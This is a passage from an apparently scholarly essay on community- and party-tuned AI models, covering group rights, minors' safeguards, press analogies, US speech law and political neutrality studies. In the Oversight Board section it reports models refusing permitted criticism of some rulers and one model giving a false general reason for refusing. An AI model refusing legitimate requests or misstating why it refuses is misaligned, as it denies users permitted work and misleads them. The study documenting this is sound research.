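Bans also tend not to last. Loewenstein himself noted that outlawed parties came back under new names, as when Czechoslovakia's Nazis became the Sudeten German Party. Former Refah politicians, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party with a milder programme and won Turkey's general election in November 2002, three months before the Grand Chamber upheld the ban on Refah.

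### Banning an organization and denying it software

Banning a party is far more drastic than denying it a language model. If the application against the NPD had succeeded, the party would have had to dissolve, the state would have taken its assets, and its members could not have founded a replacement. A party without a language model can still meet, publish and stand for election. It therefore seems reasonable to require less evidence for denying a group a language model than for banning a party.

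German law already makes this kind of distinction for public funding of parties. After the 2017 ruling, parliament changed the constitution so that the court could cut off a party's public funding because of its aims, without showing that the party might achieve them. Baume and Ragazzoni report that the court did this in January 2024 to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, which also lost its tax breaks.

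But withholding a benefit is different from forbidding people to use something they already have. The funding decision supports a government's refusal to build a model for an anti-democratic party or pay for its computing. It gives much less support to a law against running a downloaded model on the party's own machines. Such a law would be more like confiscating a printing press, and it would also stop the party from using the model to translate letters or keep its accounts. To enforce it, officials would have to find out what people run in private. Lowe warns that a society in which nobody ever did anything illiberal would probably depend on surveillance and threats, which would make it deeply illiberal.

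### Whether cheap copies change the capacity condition

The judges who declined to ban the NPD pointed to its small membership, weak organization and limited ability to campaign. A model can make up for some of these weaknesses. If 300 members each wrote two letters a week to local newspapers, they would produce 600 a week, which one member with an open-weight model could write in an afternoon.

Such a party may still lack the capacity to succeed. The judges also relied on the party's poor election results and other parties' refusal to work with it, and a model can't supply votes or coalition partners. The party's opponents can use the same models. The 2017 ruling requires specific indications that a party could succeed, so a general worry about what AI might do for extremists wouldn't be enough.

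Intimidation is a more plausible route. A movement once needed enough people to march past councillors' houses to frighten them. A few activists with a model could send each councillor in a town hundreds of personal threats that appear to come from different neighbours. If candidates began to withdraw, the movement might create an atmosphere of fear with hardly any members, and a court that looked only at membership would then underestimate the threat from the movement.

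But the ease of copying a model also weakens the case for refusing it. Rawls allows restrictions to protect other people's liberty, so a restriction that makes nobody safer fails his rule, even if the group deserves it. Once a group has a copy of the weights, cutting off its supplier does little to limit what it can do, and any other group can download the same file. The state can still act against the threats and the people who send them.

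## Women, children and dissenters inside the community

A group too small to endanger a free society can still have great power over its own members. The positions differ first on whether a community's freedom includes that power. Defenders of free realignment say it does, as long as members may leave, while a human-rights floor protects members from their own community too.

The members most at risk are women, children, gay people, religious dissenters and others whom their own group's norms disadvantage. Philosophers call such people internal minorities.

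### Okin and her critics

In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, the Stanford political philosopher Susan Moller Okin describes a tension between women's equality and the preservation of vulnerable cultures. Some of her best examples come from divorce law. In Israel, Orthodox law governs marriage and divorce between Jews, including secular ones. A wife remains married until her husband agrees to give her a document called a *get*, and some husbands demand money for it. If she has children with another man before then, religious law restricts whom those children may marry. The husband can start a new family much more easily.

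Okin borrows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that how easily people can leave an arrangement affects how much say they have in it. A husband who can leave more easily than his wife has an advantage whenever they argue about money or jobs, even if he never mentions divorce. This inequality therefore also harms wives who don't want to leave.

Okin had made her case earlier in an essay with the same title, which appeared in a 1999 book with replies from other scholars. Some thought she wanted to get rid of minority cultures. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she denies this and says she objects to giving groups special rights to guarantee that their cultures continue. In *A Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh agrees with much of her essay and calls practices such as forced marriage evil on any conceivable moral ground. The literary theorist Homi Bhabha complains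 in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that she draws "monolithic" pictures of migrant cultures from criminal cases in which defendants blamed their culture. He has a point, since a man on trial for killing his wife is not a reliable source on what his neighbours believe. In a reply published elsewhere, *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas accepts that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension but thinks multiculturalism should take precedence.

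The hardest disagreement is about women who accept the rules. Robert Post, a legal scholar, suggested that Orthodox Jewish women might see themselves as having equal dignity with men despite their different roles. Okin answered that they would be "seriously deluded", since men in their communities thank God every morning for not making them women. Parekh finds it patronizing to treat women who reject feminism as victims of indoctrination. Okin's better argument is that an older woman owes part of her standing to having kept the rules and raised her daughters to keep them, so she has reasons to defend them even if she isn't deluded. Okin therefore wants outsiders to listen especially to young women, who have the most at stake and often disagree with each other.

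By that standard, the church that built the marriage adviser should have asked its young wives what the adviser ought to say, instead of relying on sermons and counsellors' letters. If most of them wanted an adviser that tells wives to defer, Okin would presumably still object. Her critics could fairly reply that consulting women means little if only a liberal answer counts.

### Protection from outsiders and power over members

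Kymlicka answers this problem by separating two kinds of group rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on multiculturalism explains. He defends external protections, which are rights that a minority claims against outsiders to make itself less vulnerable to the larger society's economic and political power. But he rejects internal restrictions, which are rights that a minority claims against its own members.

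In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) mainly has in mind national minorities, such as the Québécois and Indigenous peoples. He points out that a government can, without violating anyone's individual rights, encourage so many settlers to move to a minority's homeland that they outvote it. He would let the minority reserve land for itself or make newcomers wait before they vote in local elections. But he adds that once relations between groups are roughly just, ignoring human rights leaves a group's weak members exposed to its powerful ones.

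The distinction is useful for AI. A community is protecting itself against outsiders when it builds a model in its own language so that its children don't have to get every answer from an American company. If it forbids its members to use any other model, it is restricting them. The marriage adviser only gives advice, so by itself it does neither, but it becomes part of an internal restriction if somebody blocks the alternatives.

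The two kinds of right are hard to separate in practice. Self-government for an Indigenous nation, for example, may include the power to adopt membership rules that discriminate against women. The legal scholar Janet Halley makes a similar objection in *Culture Constrains* about land that a tribe owns in common. Kymlicka says that members of such a tribe find it harder to borrow money because they have less property to offer as security, and he regards this as a by-product of protecting the group. Halley replies that most members will have no property they can sell or mortgage, which shuts them out of the surrounding market economy. A model could also protect a group while restricting its members. If the elders' model is the only good one in a small language, members who speak only that language depend on it, even though nobody has forbidden them anything.

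Ayelet Shachar, also a legal scholar, describes a "paradox of multicultural vulnerability" in *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies*. A state that wants to treat a minority fairly may unwittingly allow some members of that minority to be systematically mistreated, sometimes so severely that they effectively lose their rights as citizens. If a state funded the marriage adviser out of respect for the church, the whole church would benefit from keeping its customs, but the wives would be the ones giving up their salaries.

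Shachar's remedy is to divide authority over a subject between the group and the state. In marriage, for example, a religious court could decide whether a couple is still married under religious law, while the state decides how they divide their property. An AI adviser could likewise give the church's view on whether a good wife should take the job, and also tell her whether the country's law allows her to take it.

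### What *Yoder* decided about children

Adults can at least try to leave a community, but children mostly can't. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on how much control parents have over them. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out at 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would endanger the children's salvation. A county court fined each father $5.

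The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. The Amish had supported themselves for centuries and trained their teenagers in farming and housework, so the judges saw little harm in one or two fewer years of school. An expert on Amish society had testified that compulsory high school could eventually destroy the Amish church community in the United States. Justice White, who joined the majority, thought the case was close. He would have seen it very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling, and he noted that some of their children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists.

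Justice Douglas dissented in part, because he thought the other judges had considered only the parents and the state. The decision, he wrote, put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents." One of the children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religion was the only reason she wasn't in school, so Douglas agreed to clear her father. Nobody had asked the other two children what they thought, and he wanted new hearings to find out. If a child was mature enough and wanted to attend high school, he suggested, the state might be able to override the parents. He also cited estimates that in some Amish communities 30% or even 50% of members left, and they would have to earn a living outside.

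Douglas was right that the children had interests of their own, but questioning children in court is a poor way to learn what those interests are. Frieda testified at her father's criminal trial, where contradicting him would have been very hard. The thirteen-year-old who uses the school tutor would find it even harder. If he is gay, he can't publicly explain what is wrong with the lesson without outing himself to the people he fears.

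*Yoder* helps the religious schools to some extent, since their tutor teaches ordinary subjects well and the children stay in school. But the judges relied on the long record of Amish upbringing, and nobody has a comparable record for children taught by a fine-tuned model. The ruling would also be of little use to a political party that wanted its own tutor, because the Supreme Court said that rejecting modern society on purely philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did, wouldn't have been enough.

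### What leaving requires

Kukathas holds that a member who may leave is free, however much she would have to sacrifice by leaving. The political philosopher Brian Barry took a similar view of opportunities, though he used it to argue against special exemptions for minorities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry thought that religion may affect whether people want to take an opportunity but not whether they have it. The political philosopher David Miller replied that someone really has an opportunity only if she can take it without excessive sacrifice. If Miller is right, many wives who are legally free to leave have no real opportunity to leave.

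To leave a community, a person needs at least knowledge of the alternatives, money, somewhere to go and no fear of losing their children. A community's AI model can change each of these.

A member who has heard only one account of the outside world may not know what is available there, or even that the law lets her leave. This is a problem for the defence based on exit, even on its own terms. Kukathas can dismiss the difficulty of leaving, but a woman isn't choosing to stay if the marriage adviser tells her that she needs her husband's legal permission to move out. The church can prevent this without much work. The open-weight model it started from probably already contains a fair amount about family law in general, so the church mainly has to avoid training the model to withhold or distort that information, and give the model up-to-date local sources.

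The adviser's effect on money is less direct and may matter more. When it persuades the woman to turn down the job in the next town, she also gives up the income she would need to leave in five years. One piece of advice may not matter much, but following similar advice for twenty years could leave her entirely dependent on her husband. Okin describes an Indian Muslim woman whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years of marriage and five children. India's Supreme Court ordered him to support her under a law against leaving people destitute. After protests from Muslims who didn't want the court interpreting their law, parliament reversed the result in 1986. Indian courts have since restored much of the protection, but the case shows how little bargaining power a wife may have.

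A woman who leaves the community needs a bed for the first night and, later, people who will be glad to see her. The community's AI adviser can give her the number of a women's shelter, or it can warn her against the sister who left the church. An outside assistant can find the shelter too, but it can't replace the friends and relatives who may stop speaking to her.

Fear of losing her children can keep a mother from leaving even when the law is on her side. If she wrongly believes that courts always give children to the parent who stays in the faith, that belief deters her as much as a real law would. If her husband obtained her conversations with the AI adviser, he could also show a judge every message in which she said she was exhausted or had stopped praying.

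### The same advice in two households

Suppose two women, Anna and Ruth, each get the job offer and ask the marriage adviser about it. It gives them the same gentle reply, quoting scripture and telling them to defer to their husbands.

Anna joined the church at thirty and installed the adviser herself. She has savings, a sister in the next town and two other AI assistants on her phone, one of which leaves the decision to her. She talks to her sister, prays about it and turns the job down. Her sister thinks she has made a mistake, and perhaps she has, but she can apply for another job next month. The adviser gave her an opinion she had asked for and could compare with others. There is hardly any case for restricting it beyond requiring it to say whose teaching it follows.

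Ruth grew up in the church, married at nineteen and has never had a bank account. A filter on the household's internet connection blocks every assistant except the adviser, and her husband has the password. The adviser's reply is the only advice she can get without being overheard. She asks whether she could take the job anyway, and whether she would keep the children if her husband threw her out. If the adviser answers only with scripture, she learns nothing about her legal position. If the couple share an account and the adviser remembers earlier conversations, it may use what she confided to advise her husband on how to persuade her.

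Ruth might still be worse off without the adviser. Before she had it, she could ask only the minister or her mother-in-law, and either would have known that she was asking. An adviser that recommends obedience but keeps her questions private and tells her the law is better than having only those two to ask. One that reports her to the elders may be worse than no adviser, because she may tell it doubts she has never said aloud. The filter isolates Ruth, so removing only the adviser would just take away another source of information.

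The adviser's builders usually can't tell Anna from Ruth, because both type much the same question. They should therefore design it with Ruth in mind, because she could lose years if it leaves out a sentence about the law, whereas Anna would spend only a few seconds reading one. Anna and Ruth are invented, and it would take fieldwork to establish how many members of real communities live like one or the other.

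### Safeguards and the charge of liberalizing

Four safeguards follow from these arguments:

- A community model tells its users whose teaching it follows.
- It answers truthfully when they ask about the law or where to find outside help. It may add that the community hopes they won't need either.
- It doesn't report them to elders, spouses or employers, and nobody else in the household can read their conversations. If a child is being abused or someone's life is in danger, any report goes to the outside authorities that a human counsellor would contact.
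- It follows separate rules for minors. The school tutor may teach the faith's view of homosexuality as the faith's view, but it also tells pupils where to get confidential help outside the school. Parents can see how their son is doing in maths, but not that he asked about being gay.

The rule for minors should depend partly on age, since parents have a better claim to know what a six-year-old asks than what a fifteen-year-old does. The rule against reporting is easiest to keep if the model runs on the user's own device, because whoever operates a server can usually read what passes through it.

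A strict community can object that these rules already liberalize it. In Patten's terms, the rules are not neutral in effect. The Amish objected to high school partly because they feared that mere exposure to other values would draw their children away, and the expert witness thought the fear was justified. An adviser that tells wives about shelters may make leaving seem more normal. Elders who believe they answer to God for their members' souls will also want to know who is in trouble.

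The objection is correct, but it doesn't defeat the first three safeguards. A community that answers its critics by saying that members can leave must let them learn that they can and think about it without being punished. Secrecy doesn't require liberal beliefs either. The Catholic Church forbids priests to reveal what they hear in confession, and its teaching on marriage is strict. The safeguards also demand much less than Okin did. She wanted any group seeking official recognition in a liberal society to make both its teaching and its practices consistent with basic equality between men and women. Under the safeguards, the adviser could still tell Ruth to obey.

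The rules for minors need a different justification, because the freedom to leave is of little use to a child who can't leave. They rest on the harm to the child and on Douglas's point that children have interests of their own. A defender of free realignment could consistently accept the first three safeguards and reject the rules for minors.

Who imposes the rules also matters. In *Culture Beyond Gender*, the sociologist Saskia Sassen (1999) observes that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the society around them. She thinks that reducing this discrimination may weaken the demand for group rights and so help the fight against norms that oppress women. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev goes further, arguing that a state can't simply force a group it has oppressed to stop discriminating against women, except in cases of serious physical harm. A government that inspected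 only the advisers of an unpopular religious minority would give its women a reason to side with the elders. The same safeguards should therefore apply to secular counselling services, whose users also need to know the law and may have husbands who want to read their messages.

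## Whether a partisan model is like a partisan newspaper

Religious and political groups published one-sided news and advice long before they could train models. Democracies have party newsletters, Catholic weeklies and socialist dailies, and hardly anyone thinks the state should make them present the other side. A defender of community models can fairly ask why a church's AI adviser should meet a stricter standard than its newspaper. The comparison fits some models better than others, mainly because a newspaper prints the same words for everyone, while a chatbot answers one person in private.

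### Diversity between outlets or within each one

Media scholars distinguish two ways for a public to hear different views. Under external pluralism, each outlet may be as partisan as it likes, and diversity comes from having many outlets. Under internal pluralism, each outlet has to carry different views itself. Britain uses both. Its newspapers openly take sides, while its broadcasters must by law report the news impartially.

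The US Supreme Court considered both in two cases about a right of reply. *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) began when a radio evangelist attacked Fred Cook on air. Cook had written a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. He asked a small Pennsylvania station for free time to reply, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered the station to provide it. The judges upheld the order. They reasoned that more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, so the government may require a licensed station to share its frequency. They also put listeners' rights above the broadcaster's.

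Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the court refused to apply the same rule to a newspaper. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the Florida legislature, wanted the Herald to print his replies to editorials criticizing him, and a Florida law gave him that right. The judges unanimously struck the law down, holding that editors decide what to print and that an editor who must print replies from everyone he criticizes may find it safer to avoid criticism. They were not persuaded by the argument that many cities had only one newspaper left.

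By this reasoning, a community model is more like a newspaper than a radio station. Nobody needs a licence to fine-tune an open-weight model, and one church can do it without preventing another from doing the same. Few companies can afford to train a leading general-purpose assistant, but that scarcity is economic, like the shortage of newspapers in *Tornillo*. American law therefore gives little support for requiring the party's news writer to carry its opponents' replies.

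That doesn't show that external pluralism works well for models. External pluralism requires readers who can find the other outlets and tell them apart, and several features of newspapers help readers do both.

### What a newspaper has that a model may lack

A newspaper has a named editor who decides what goes in and is responsible for it. The church's leaders chose the marriage adviser's training examples, but no one decided that it should tell a particular woman to refuse her job. The news writer is also less like a newsroom than it seems, because an editor could hardly check several hundred stories a day. A community can partly make up for this by naming someone responsible for the model's training, instructions and sources.

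Readers of a party paper also usually know its allegiance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, would encourage similar openness about models. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, and that it may avoid this by being truthful about the model's aims. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026), a summary by lawyers, explains that the notice must be prominent enough to counter any contrary impression from the marketing or design. By that standard, the marriage adviser does well and the news writer does badly, since it puts the party's name in small type under what looks like ordinary local news. But the FTC mostly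 has power over businesses, so the policy might not reach a church or party. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* also points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

A newspaper's text is fixed, so a rival can buy a copy, quote the worst paragraph and rebut it. A rival can do the same with the news writer's stories if everyone gets the same ones, but not with the adviser's answers, because each woman sees only her own and the next may get different wording. It helps a little if the church publishes the model's weights, because a critic can then ask it the same question a thousand times and report how often it tells wives to obey, which nobody could do with a minister. The critic still can't see what the model told a particular woman after an hour of conversation.

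Newspapers can also be liable for libel, and *Walters v. OpenAI* tested whether a chatbot's developer can be too. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and hadn't believed the answer. A newspaper could hardly defend a libel by printing such a warning on its front page. If other courts follow this ruling, people will have less protection against libel by chatbots than by newspapers. In either case, libel law protects only the people whom false statements are about, so it gives no remedy to a wife who turns down a job because an adviser misstated the law to her.

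The last feature is the reader's choice. Somebody who dislikes a newspaper can stop buying it or read a second one. Anna, who has other assistants on her phone, can do the same with the adviser. But Ruth can't, because her husband controls the internet connection, and the thirteen-year-old didn't choose the school tutor. Even adults who can choose may not look for a second opinion. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, although newspaper readers have the same preference.

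### A columnist and a counsellor

Suppose a religious weekly prints a column that tells wives to put their husbands' wishes before a career. A woman with a job offer reads it and thinks that the columnist doesn't know her husband, who dislikes every change at first and usually comes round. The column can't answer her, but if she tells an AI marriage adviser the same thing, it can reply that patience with a husband like hers is exactly what scripture asks. It can then answer her next doubt, and if it keeps a record of their conversations, it can remind her of something she confessed in an earlier one.

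Experiments can measure how much more persuasive this makes a model. But a private conversation also lacks the check that Mill relied on with newspapers, which was that an opponent could reply before anyone acted. Nobody else is there to tell the woman that the adviser has misquoted scripture.

The marriage adviser is therefore closer to a pastoral counsellor than to a newspaper. People don't expect a priest to be neutral about marriage, but they do expect him to keep secrets and to put the person he is counselling before the parish's reputation. The school tutor does the work of a teacher or a textbook. Of the three, only the news writer does a newspaper's job, so the press analogy is a stronger defence of it than of the other two.

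### Partisanship and propaganda

Critics of the party's news writer would call its stories propaganda. The word is useful only if it means more than news that somebody dislikes. Partisan reporting becomes propaganda when it relies on deceit, concealment or power over other news sources.

Suppose the town council opens a new bus station over budget. A political party's newspaper leads with the overspend and quotes two angry shopkeepers. The story is slanted, but a rival paper can lead with the shorter journey times. If the party knowingly reports double the real overspend, it deceives readers. If it publishes the story under the name of an invented independent newspaper, every fact may be true, but readers don't know to discount it. And if the party runs the council and has the library block every other news site, even an honest, clearly labelled story becomes part of a system of propaganda,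 because residents have nothing to compare it with.

These distinctions also help classify real models. Truth Social's search assistant mostly favoured conservative outlets, which is ordinary partisanship. Gab told its chatbot to deny well-documented history, which is deceit if the people who wrote the instructions knew the denials were false. The invented news writer comes closest to concealment, which the party could correct by printing its name at the top in normal type.

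### Whether American courts treat a model's output as speech

*Tornillo* protects a community model only if courts regard its output as somebody's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social networks remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. But the majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as an editor does. It added that a state may not interfere with those choices just to improve the ideological balance. The majority did not decide whether the same reasoning covers feeds that respond only to what users do online. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

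In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to hold that the output is protected speech. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a law review article, stresses that she limited this refusal to that stage and did not make it a holding. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could take up the question.

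Free-speech groups disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. The EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts her scepticism with the Georgia ruling, which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

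Later cases haven't settled the matter. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's argument that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that the law would force the company to change training data and system prompts to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, but on equality grounds. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the court then suspended enforcement at the request of all three parties, so the pause doesn't show that xAI was right.

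xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge pointed to the company's delay in suing and to the state's undisputed interest in curbing such images. Those reasons have little bearing on a model that expresses political or religious opinions.

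A church that trains a model on its own sermons has a better claim under *Moody* than the maker of a companion chatbot, because people chose the message and the model exists to deliver it. The users' right to receive speech may matter even more. It doesn't depend on whether a machine can have opinions, and it would also protect a dissenter who wants to consult a model her church condemns.

### Political pressure on chatbots

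Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes complaints by American politicians both that AI companies censor their models and that they don't censor them enough. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressured them to censor lawful speech in AI products. That July, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with a claim for deceptive business practices. He alleged that their chatbots had put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers "deeply misleading" and demanded documents about how the companies select or suppress material.

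A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and two legal scholars told Platformer that Bailey couldn't lawfully use consumer law to change it. They relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association claimed that a New York regulator had pressured insurers to drop it because of its politics. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such coercion, if proved, violates the First Amendment. But one of the scholars, Evelyn Douek, said the rule matters little if companies would rather appease politicians than resist them. Bailey had only four companies to write to, and would have found it much harder to pressure hundreds of churches, clubs and newspapers that each ran their own model. This is an argument for external pluralism.

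Also in July 2025, President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 directs agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documents from sellers, such as usage policies and model descriptions. It also calls for a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The order is less neutral than the phrase "ideological neutrality" suggests, since its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

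Even so, a purchasing rule restricts much less than a ban. An agency that buys a model is choosing a tool for its own work, as a ministry does when it chooses which newspapers to order for its staff. The developer may still sell a different version to everybody else, and the rule doesn't affect a church that never wanted a federal contract. Under a ban, the church could face penalties for offering its AI adviser to its members.

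A government can still misuse its purchasing power. If it refused a balanced model because the same company's public chatbot had ranked Trump last, it would be punishing speech outside the contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court allowed a towing company to sue a city that had stopped using it after the company's owner supported the mayor's opponent. A large customer can also influence products that it doesn't buy. According to *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), AI companies have reacted to the order by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality.

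### Which rulers chatbots will criticize

A model can also favour the powerful even if nobody has announced a policy. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it put seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Two asked for criticism, as a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for text that justified or joked about violence.

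The requests concerned five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, the researchers named four targets, such as the leader and the government, and repeated every request five times. They wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to them. They collected 13,524 usable responses.

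On average, the models refused 14% of requests to criticize authorities in the permissive places and 34% in the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
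| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some of these figures conflict with the study's separate table on Taiwan, apparently because rows were swapped, so small differences between models may not be meaningful. The differences between rulers are clearer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five protest flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles III, but refused all five against each of China's Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. When it refused one against Turkey's president, it gave the false reason that it couldn't target any political figure "regardless of country".

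Restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about it, against 47.5% for the other permissive places. The models may have learned to be wary of anything connected with a tense dispute. When asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive places. But when they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting if the place was restrictive. The models mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of those answers, so many may reflect concern for the protester more than sympathy for the ruler. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave on Chinese authorities were favourable.

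The Oversight Board can't tell whether the refusals come from training data, alignment training or deliberate restrictions. A state may be able to influence a model without giving an AI company any orders. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes research published in Nature that found that government-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. ChatGPT replied that China generally isn't considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots this way.

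In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts the Oversight Board's data with the FTC's largely hypothetical worries about ideological steering. The data also show a weakness in external pluralism. Someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer against the Saudi government can get one from Grok 4 Fast after another model refuses. But she has to know that the refusal is specific to that model, and the model's reply may present it as a general rule. With a party newspaper, she can at least judge from its reputation what it is likely to leave out.

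### One source that both sides trust

Stray and colleagues prefer internal pluralism for at least some models. They would rather have one AI source that everybody trusts than several conflicting sources, each trusted by a different hostile group. They propose that a neutral answer to a dispute about values is one that both sides approve of about equally and as much as possible.

Let s₁ and s₂ be each side's average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer could raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. The frontier is needed because an answer that both sides hate equally has no gap but is useless.

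To test this, the researchers chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten questions on each from Reddit posts. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

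| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were nearly even, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. The balanced answer came closest to the ideal on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%. People's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that argued their own case. The gap was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% because many objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides".

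This is good evidence that many partisans don't need a partisan model for a single answer. It doesn't show that they would keep using a balanced one for months, or trust it outside a study. People can also approve of an inaccurate answer, which is partly why the researchers chose disputes about values. The method is less attractive when one side denies the other's equal standing. If the question were whether wives should obey their husbands, an answer that satisfied both sides equally might have to treat women's equality as one of two options, which is Lowe's objection to meeting in the middle.

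Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for models designed for advocacy, but they call it an essential public good to have some widely used models that people broadly trust. They also suggest studying whether people could trust a model that is openly aligned with one view, since mediators with close ties to one party in a conflict sometimes succeed.

One can therefore support both partisan models and a trusted common source, just as Britain has both partisan newspapers and impartial broadcasters. The common source matters most where external pluralism is failing. In a town where the party's news writer supplies most of the local news, a second partisan news writer would give residents an opposing account of the bus station, but they would still need a source they trusted to tell them how much the station cost.

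## What tuned models do to their answers and their readers

A community tunes a model to change its answers, and critics worry that those answers will then change people. Researchers have measured both effects, but in separate studies and mostly with models they set up themselves. There is fairly strong evidence about how a single conversation affects a stranger's opinion, but much less about how years of friendly advice affect a believer.

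### Training on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions about men and women. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the answers, sometimes after being told, for example, to reply as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

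Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. To find out how much these differences between raters carry over into a model, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven small models separately on each group's ratings. The resulting models differed by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberals or White participants showed slightly more emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants.

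That last result seems counterintuitive, since conservatives and Black participants had given the higher marks. Perhaps generous raters give a model fewer examples of what to avoid. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but someone with a different idea of emotional awareness might rank the models differently.

The researchers' technical decisions mattered more than the choice of group. When they trained on every rating, including ratings that contradicted each other, toxicity fell by 24 points compared with the untuned model. It fell by 16 points when they settled disagreements by majority vote, and by 4 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Part of the gap may be due to the amount of training data, because raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and keeping only unanimous ratings discards all of those.

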